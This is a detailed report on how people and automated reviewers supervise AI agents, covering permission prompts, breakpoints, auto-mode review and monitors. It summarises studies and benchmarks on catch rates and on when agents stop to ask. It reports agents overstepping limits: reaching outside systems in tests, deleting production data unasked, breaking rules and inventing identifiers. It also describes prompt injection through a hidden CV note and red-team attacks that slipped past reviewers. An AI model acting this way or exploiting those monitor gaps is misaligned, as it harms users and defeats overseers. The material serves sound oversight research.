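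Poor disclosure is still a problem for a company deciding whether to leave an agent alone. A log can show the engineer in the morning which accounts the agent merged but offer no way to separate them. Shi and DiFranzo fear that detailed logs will pass for accountability while users have to find and prove errors when it is too late to prevent the harm. Customers are in a worse position than the engineer, because a customer whose account disappears in a merge may not know that an agent was involved. Only one of the 63 documents clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action.

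The company can test what its tools will restore. Before the first overnight run, an engineer could merge some accounts on a test system, let other records change for a day, and then try to reverse the merges. Until the reversal works, the company should treat the live run as irreversible, regardless of the product's documentation.

### When the limits fail

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems during tests, some of which were misconfigured. Both companies paused some training or testing in response.

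Both developers know their agents better than most customers do, so a customer has little reason to trust its own limits just because they are in place. A tired reviewer who misses one dangerous action in ten still stops the other nine, but a faulty limit can expose every run. If a company builds all its overnight machines from a template with a wrong network setting, every run is exposed until someone finds the mistake, which could take months when nobody is watching.

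The company can reduce the danger by relying on more than one boundary. If the isolated machine turns out to have a network connection, an agent with no password for the live database and no permission to send email can still do only limited damage. But the protections have to be able to fail separately, because one administrator account that controls the machine, the passwords and the backups could undo all three at once.

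A person or other software also has to watch for failures. Before each run, a program inside the machine can confirm that the machine can't reach the live database or the internet. During the run, an automated reviewer can check the agent's actions, and a separate monitor can raise an alarm at any unexpected connection. An overnight alarm is not much use if no one is on call, so the software should be able to shut the machine down by itself. Since the agent is working on a disposable copy, the company would lose only one night's work to a false alarm.

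## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

A permission prompt protects a company only if the person reading it refuses the bad action. Breakpoints also rely on a person to catch bad actions, as does automated review when it passes a doubtful case to a person. For decades the evidence came from other work, such as watching radar screens, running industrial plants and answering alerts in clinics. Since 2025 several groups have tested people supervising AI agents, and many of the catch rates they report are low.

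### What researchers knew before agents

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals during long watches. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about one in six of these jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

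A prompt requires more from the user than a pointer does, because the work stops until somebody answers, so medical alerts are a closer comparison. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose record system showed them reminders during patients' visits. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by about 30% for each additional reminder in the visit, and by about 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline with time alone, so repetition seems to have caused the decline. Clinicians who have stopped reading alerts dismiss them to get on with the visit, whereas users who have stopped reading an agent's prompts approve them so that the work can continue. Automation bias also makes approval more likely, since people who defer to a system's suggestion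 don't look for evidence against it.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) presents an argument about industrial control rooms, not an experiment. She observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch for failures, which Mackworth's observers did badly after half an hour. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator can't check each decision and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. In the database clean-up, an engineer who receives 300 proposed merges can see that the list looks sensible without knowing whether merge 214 combines the records of two different people.

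Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Agents that propose commands are already choosing what to do.

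### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a controlled study of permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the displayed command, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

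The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which only the testers or only auto mode was right, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

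People added very little to the reviewer. Testers would have stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed if the company had shown them only those commands. They also approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so any design that hands blocked actions to a person risks having most of them approved. People might make better decisions if prompts were rare and included the reviewer's reason, but the study did not test this.

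Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the research on repeated alerts, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who saw it after 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start.

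Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the reviewer that did well in it. The testers had nothing to lose, and they may have approved deletions because they assumed an artificial project contained nothing worth protecting. An engineer working on a live customer database would have more reason to check. The study also used only one kind of prompt, a request to run a command. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in the same sessions.

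The study's most important omission is a group of testers who saw only three or four prompts, each with a clear explanation of what the command would do. That group would have tested breakpoints directly. Without it, the study shows that people are poor at spotting one bad command among many routine ones, but not how well they would judge a few that were clearly explained.

Anthropic examined user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, which partly answers the objection about artificial projects. But they had chosen their own mode, and the flagging may have worked differently on the two kinds of session.

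### Rejecting plans and refusing prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users evidently pay a different kind of attention to plans, which are written in ordinary language, appear once, and concern what the user wants, whereas a permission prompt often concerns a command the user didn't write and may not understand. By June 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

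The two percentages can't show that people catch more errors in plans. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them. A user may also reject a sound plan because it uses the wrong library, runs too long or gives them a new idea. Someone who rejected 39% of plans on taste alone would reject about 39% of the bad ones by chance. Researchers need to know which plans are bad before they can test whether people recognise them.

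In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested 248 people with an agent that handled everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings, in a simulation. Experts had graded the agent's six plans, three of which were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In every group, at least 75% judged the sound plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly, depending on the task and the group. Participants trusted most of the plans, and letting them edit the plans did not help them tell sound ones from flawed ones.

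The strict grading makes the participants look worse than they were. One flawed plan still led to a correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was reasonable. But another plan put two payments into a single step, the agent made only one of them, and every run of the unedited plan failed. No more than 20% of the participants who had to use that plan as written distrusted it.

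Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits fixed the payment task in 10% to 13% of cases, but lowered the average quality of the three sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. A high rejection rate could therefore partly reflect changes that make plans worse.

The experiment also tested supervision of single steps. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. About 6% of runs succeeded when the agent executed the plan alone, compared with 23% when participants could correct each action. More than three-quarters of the participants who could correct each action still ended with a wrong result. Participants with more control also reported a higher mental load.

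### Fewer prompts in plainer words

Permission prompts are often hard to judge even for someone who is paying attention. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In their collection of 290 reports of agents misusing files, problems with human review contributed to 105. Users had switched approval off in 80 of those 105, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them what the command would do (some reports involved both).

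People stop reading approval prompts. Of 16 agent users in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a short series of plain prompts works well, as it should if length and obscurity are the whole problem. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

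| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, on all 18 actions | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed eight harmless actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven bad ones | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action | 10.9 on average | About 40% |

All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The clearer prompts may be one reason, but bad actions were also much more common, at seven in 18, and the study took about 11 minutes. An unrequested action could still be welcome. In the first group, 30 of 34 people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The group blocked about 68% of the other bad actions.

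Removing harmless prompts did not lead people to block more bad actions. The second group answered only ten prompts, seven of them for bad actions, and blocked no more of these than the first group, which answered all 18. The first group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. About 65% of the first group and 64% of the second refused the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the action most like the dangers in the database clean-up. Neither group had time to grow tired, though, so the comparison can't show what fewer prompts would do in a six-hour session.

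The third group in effect chose its own breakpoints. Participants picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. In 56 of these prompts, the assistant asked to do something the participant had said before the session it should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision. It isn't clear why this group approved more than the others did, because its members' rules affected which prompts they saw. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

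Two other papers consider fatigue, but neither establishes how strong it is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its supervisor about five actions a day with one that asks about 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the supervisor stops reading. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions in which every prompt makes the next approval more likely. Under its central assumptions, attacks succeed in 35% of sessions if the agent asks about everything and in 62% if it never asks, so even a fatigued supervisor is much better than none. But the best policy depends on how quickly the supervisor is assumed to tire, and reducing the number of prompts helps only if the agent still asks about the dangerous actions.

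### Finding mistakes in finished work

Unlike an approval prompt, a milestone review gives people a result they can test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they liked.

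The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely with task difficulty, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also rose with programming skill, from about 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support the argument that supervisors need to keep practising the job they supervise.

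People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect. They also left the keyboard idle for a larger share of the time when they succeeded, so counting clicks and keystrokes might make the more careful reviewers look less engaged. Repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that working slowly causes success.

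In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-presented evidence helps people judge answers from agents that search the web. Their new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged eight finished answers each. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with an ordinary log of the agent's steps.

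| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. It made checking faster, but it also made participants more confident when they missed a wrong answer. The green ticks may have contributed to this, because they appeared beside every requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. In an earlier round of the research, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

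The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, but it suggests that a company should be wary of evidence the agent prepares about its own actions. In the clean-up, the summary "all merged accounts share an email address" would reassure an engineer who had forgotten that family members sometimes share one. If the engineer picked merged accounts at random and checked them against order histories, the results would be harder to misread.

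Deliberate deception is harder still to detect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with an agent that an attacker had manipulated, for instance through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Participants were doing ordinary tasks and had not been told to look for an attack, so their catch rate is not comparable with those of people reviewing work for errors.

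### Whether friction helps

Friction is anything that makes a supervisor stop and think before approving. Some evidence from outside agent research suggests that it helps. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when they had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on this work when they propose that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's.

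Experiments with agents provide less direct evidence. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased users' trust in an agent, apparently because a system that displays warnings seems open about its risks. They conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and make checking easy. The clean-up script would do both if it stopped and opened two doubtful accounts side by side, whereas a banner above it would neither interrupt the work nor make checking easy.

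Seeing an agent fail can also make people check its work more carefully, but the effect may fade quickly. In the Python experiment, people who had just seen the agent's code fail a check fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but it rests on 18 people, and the tasks differed between the two groups. Across all tasks, they found no improvement after a visible failure.

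Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, including any defects they had missed. Their success rate with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received feedback before the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, the result gives companies a reason to tell supervisors which planted errors they missed instead of only recording the score.

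### What each side can still claim

Supporters of continuous supervision can no longer treat permission prompts as a dependable barrier, but they can still argue that prompts stop some harm and that even a 14% catch rate is better than none where a company has no other check. Researchers have tested live monitoring much less. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people could watch a web agent and take over at any time while it ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that finished without a timeout or technical error, 16 ended with a wrong result. Those were ordinary mistakes by people dividing their attention, so the study provides little evidence about someone whose only job is to watch for a dangerous command. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most controlled research on overseeing AI uses artificial tasks and indirect measures.

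There is still a case for breakpoints, but a narrower one. People do engage with plans, and they catch more when they can test a result and know the work well. But Yan's second group got fewer, clearly worded prompts and did no better, so a company that replaces 200 prompts with three also needs to change what reviewers do at those three. If 15 of 300 proposed merges are wrong, a random sample of 50 will include at least one wrong merge about 94% of the time. An engineer may not look if all they have to do is click "approve", but requiring them to look up each of the 50 customers gives them a real chance of finding the error.

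Automated review has the strongest result in comparisons with manual prompts, although that result comes from the company that sells the reviewer. Its weak point is the person who makes the final decision. The second group in Yan's study worked much as supporters of automated review recommend, with a model clearing routine actions and passing every bad one to a human, but the humans approved 46% of the bad actions. For actions that should never happen, such as sending the customer list to an outside service, it is safer to always block the action than to ask a person to approve it.

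These findings also strengthen the case for unattended work, since removing a prompt that people approve anyway loses little protection. But they don't support leaving all the checking until morning. Participants in the Python study had working code and no deadline, and they still missed 61% of the defects that the automatic checks had missed. An engineer who wants to rely on a morning review is better off writing the tests before the agent starts, while it is still clear what a correct result looks like.

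## Do agents and automated reviewers stop at the right moments?

If people miss many of the bad actions they are asked to review, more depends on the software. An agent has to notice when it needs something only a person can supply, and ask for it. An automated reviewer has to step in when another system is about to take a wrong action. A model may be good at one and poor at the other, because asking requires it to judge its own uncertainty, while stepping in requires it to judge another system's work.

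Agents and automated reviewers can fail to stop when they should, or stop when nothing is wrong. A test has to count both errors, because an agent that asked about every row in a customer database would never miss a necessary question, but nobody would want to use it.

### How often Claude Code asks

In its February 2026 study of how people supervise agents, Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code stopped on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and its stops increased faster than their interruptions as tasks got harder.

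In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, agents most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). They also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). Some of these stops involve little judgement, since an agent without a password often can't continue. Stopping for approval matters most before the live run or the emails.

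Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and takes its more frequent questions on hard tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before it starts work, may affect how often it stops. Suppose Claude asks a question in 10 of every 100 simple tasks and 20 of every 100 hard ones. If five of the simple tasks and 40 of the hard ones need a question, Claude is asking too often on the simple tasks and missing at least half the necessary questions on the hard ones. To measure these errors, researchers need to know which tasks have missing information, so they create tasks with known gaps.

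### Tests with missing information

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an underspecified version of a well-known set of programming problems to test whether models notice missing information, ask useful questions and use the answers. Models that could interact with a user did up to 74% better than models that had only the incomplete description.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, is a harder test. The researchers took 300 tasks, half programming and half database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Other tasks contain ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent can question a language model that plays a colleague and supplies a missing fact only when asked about that fact specifically. Agents can't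 get far by guessing, because the researchers kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking questions.

The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that are aimed at a gap. It combines them into one score:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The table shows the corresponding error rates, which are the share of gaps left unresolved and the share of questions that resolved no gap. A pass means the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

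| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps left unresolved | Questions aimed at no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
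| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 65% | 74% |

The models asked too few useful questions, leaving between 39% and 77% of the gaps unresolved, and about half or more of their questions were needless. The fall in pass rates exaggerates the problem, though, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a task only 41% of the time. The simulated colleague also recognises only the gaps on its list, so a sensible question about something else counts as needless.

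Trinh and colleagues also tested when the gaps become visible. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent told to raise all its questions at the planning stage is therefore likely to miss most of them, including the one about families that share an email address.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

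The kind of gap in the instructions matters as well as the number of gaps. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 48 tasks with full instructions and six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran all seven versions three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the software around the model), or 20,160 runs in all. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the value of an answer from how well the same agent did with full instructions.

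When the instructions left out the goal, agents finished only 14% of runs, so the failure was usually easy to see. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full instructions, but broke at least one unstated rule in 95% of runs. None of the finished runs complied with all the rules. Agents can hardly be blamed for breaking rules they never saw, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the rules, so the 95% doesn't show how often agents would break rules in ordinary work.

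The published averages imply that the agents asked questions in only about 5% to 10% of runs with missing restrictions, compared with at least 24% of runs with a missing goal. An agent has a reason to stop when it doesn't know what to produce, but not when it is unaware of a restriction. For example, if a company must keep accounts with an open complaint separate and nobody tells the agent, the agent will probably merge them without asking. The company has to write such rules down or block the agent's access to those accounts.

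How often an agent asks also depends heavily on its harness. Across the incomplete versions, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, but in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which treats escalation as a choice between risking an error and using a person's time, found that models also differ substantially in how they escalate. A company that changes either the model or the harness should therefore retest whether its agent stops at the right moments.

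### Needless questions and late stops

Newer models still ask needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, including agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

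The agents were better at following an explicit preference about when to ask than at judging this for themselves. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. Users left out more details on tasks that involved finding information, but GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of those cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. These results suggest that it is better for a person to set breakpoints in advance than to leave the agent to work out where to stop.

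Asking a question helps an agent only if the answer is right. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and agents that received such an answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. An engineer who answers from memory when an agent asks about duplicate accounts could mislead it in the same way.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led an agent to ask about 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mixture of vague and clear instructions, the agent decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Agents trained with other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates, but their accuracy was quite different because some also asked about clear instructions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to ask better questions on one of two types of task, and the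 improvement carried over to the other. Neither result shows how such an agent would behave over several hours of real work.

Agents are also slow to give up on tasks they cannot complete. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with an obstacle they could not remove. Agents made another 38.9 tool calls on average after seeing enough evidence to know this. Only 20% of runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34% continued until the software cut them off at 80 steps. A tool for escalating to a person helped considerably overall, but it saved only one to four calls with some models. A limit on steps or time would end such runs sooner.

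### A supervisor that can replace one action

A reviewer has to judge a run before knowing how it will end. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well five models do this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders, corrects stock figures and emails customers. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model sees the run so far and the agent's proposed action. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another. It can intervene only once per run and can't send the agent advice.

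To find out what an intervention achieved, the researchers replayed the run:

1. They restored the simulated office to its state just before the action.
2. They carried out the supervisor's replacement and let the same agent continue alone, five times.
3. They went back to the same point, carried out the agent's original action, and again let the agent continue five times.
4. They subtracted the second success rate from the first.

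If the agent succeeds four times out of five after the replacement and once out of five after its original action, the intervention raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. The comparison matters because an agent sometimes recovers by luck on a second attempt. The researchers also deducted five points for every intervention to discourage needless interruptions.

Each supervisor saw 87 runs, 62 of which had failed and 25 of which had succeeded.

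| Supervisor | Net gain over all runs, in points | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 |

All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they rarely missed that something was wrong. They differed more in when and how they intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run but gained the least. It tended to act early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the action at hand. The agent could then still make the same mistake. In the clean-up, such a supervisor would make the agent reread the schema before its first merge, then let it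 merge the wrong accounts an hour later.

The same model did much better with hindsight. When Canale and Soulis showed it each complete run, told it the run had failed and let it change any one action, its repairs gained 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 live. Three other models showed no reliable difference between the two tests. Even so, a company shouldn't choose a live reviewer by how well it explains past failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download and run, was one of the two best live supervisors.

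The false alarms did little harm in this experiment because the agent usually finished the task anyway. They would matter more if each one interrupted a person. In the experiment, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than a company would accept. If only 50 runs in 1,000 were going to fail, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's rates would intervene in all 50 and in about 304 of the 950 good runs. With Claude Haiku 5.5's rates, it would intervene in about 49 of the bad runs and 38 of the good ones. The false-alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 25 good runs. Claude Haiku 5.5's one false alarm in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

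The supervised agents were all small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also excluded failures that the agent often corrected when it tried again. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot or that need more than one correction. No people acted as supervisors, so the experiment can't show whether a model supervises better than an engineer would.

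### What auto mode misses and what it blocks

In a March 2026 post, Anthropic published figures on both kinds of error made by the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. The figures show what the slower second check adds to the fast first one.

| What Anthropic measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
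| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the fast check was right to block. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because, in a clean-up with 200 similar tool calls, the fast check alone would block about 17 harmless ones, close to the limit of 20 blocks at which permission prompts return. With both checks, the expected number is less than one.

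Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the 52 cases behind it came from real work. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may be worse at catching.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. A mistaken block does little harm when the agent finds another method, but a person who had to review every block would see mostly false alarms and might start approving every action. The software company Gusto reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions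 since mid-May 2026. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many blocks were correct.

By August, besides the study of paid testers, Anthropic had results from a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research tested the automated reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that total includes attacks Anthropic had seen and could tune the reviewer against. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

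The 7% and 8% miss rates come from attacks that Apollo Research designed to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so they don't measure how often it misses problems in ordinary use. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Ordinary mistakes might be easier to catch because nobody is trying to hide them, or harder because an overeager action often looks like a reasonable way to do what the user asked.

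### Why flagged sessions can mislead

Anthropic's comparison of flagged user sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval, and the gap held at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, which may not be typical of all sessions. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, and 63 of those contain serious harm. They flag 4,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more to flag, and 96 of those do. The rates match Anthropic's 6.3% and 2.4%, but auto mode has produced more harmful sessions in total. If the systems had flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, the same rates would mean 24 harmful sessions in auto mode and 63 under manual approval.

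To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know how many sessions there were in each mode, how many of those the systems flagged, and how much harm they failed to flag. Anthropic's post gives none of these numbers. Anthropic could settle the question by grading a random sample of all sessions, though serious harm is probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

### What a block costs

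An agent that is stopped from taking a bad action still has to finish its task some other way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents manage this. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, with rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. In one arrangement, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then, in a separate role, checked the proposal against the rules. If it rejected the action, the agent could try again.

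The table shows the share of airline tasks that the agents completed within a given number of turns. A turn is one exchange between the agent and the simulated customer.

| Turns | GPT-OSS-20B, no reviewer | GPT-OSS-20B, with reviewer | GLM-4-9B, no reviewer | GLM-4-9B, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 20.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| 15 | 22.7% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
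| 30 | 22.7% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, review lowered the success rate by almost seven percentage points after five turns but made no difference after 30. GLM-4-9B's final success rate was slightly lower with a reviewer, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Review therefore seems to delay success more than prevent it, if the agent has time to recover. The setup with a reviewer also required processing 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, although some of that was for the extra planning.

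These figures show the effect of giving an agent more time on the same tasks, not of giving it longer tasks. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to do something wrong. In the shop tasks, the reviewer stopped 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden actions. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one forbidden action gets through is about 6% when the agent attempts one, 26% when it attempts five and 46% when it attempts ten.

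Agents broke a rule in most of the tasks they completed. Depending on the model and the setting, they completed 0% to 4.7% of tasks without a violation when they had the reviewer, and 0% to 2.6% when they did not. The most common violation was inventing a customer or order number instead of looking it up. Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary software should check whether each number came from an earlier lookup, since this takes no judgement. The database company could check customer numbers the same way before any merge.

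After a block, the agents usually looped or stalled, and at best about a quarter of the runs with a block succeeded. This is partly because the agents were weak. They completed only 21.3% of runs that had no blocks or errors, compared with 18.7% of runs where the reviewer's rejections were the only setback. Better agents may recover more often, as Codex did after four of the seven refusals in OpenAI's example, though seven cases is a very small sample.

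*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates its certainty about the verifier tax as "very low" because nobody has independently replicated the study. The survey still recommends that reviewers judge whole plans as well as single actions, since an agent may try another way to reach the same forbidden result. Sah and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer tell the agent what it can safely do next. For example, if a reviewer blocks the live run of the clean-up script, it could tell the agent to show the engineer the test results and ask for permission.

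## How reversibility changes the supervision a task needs

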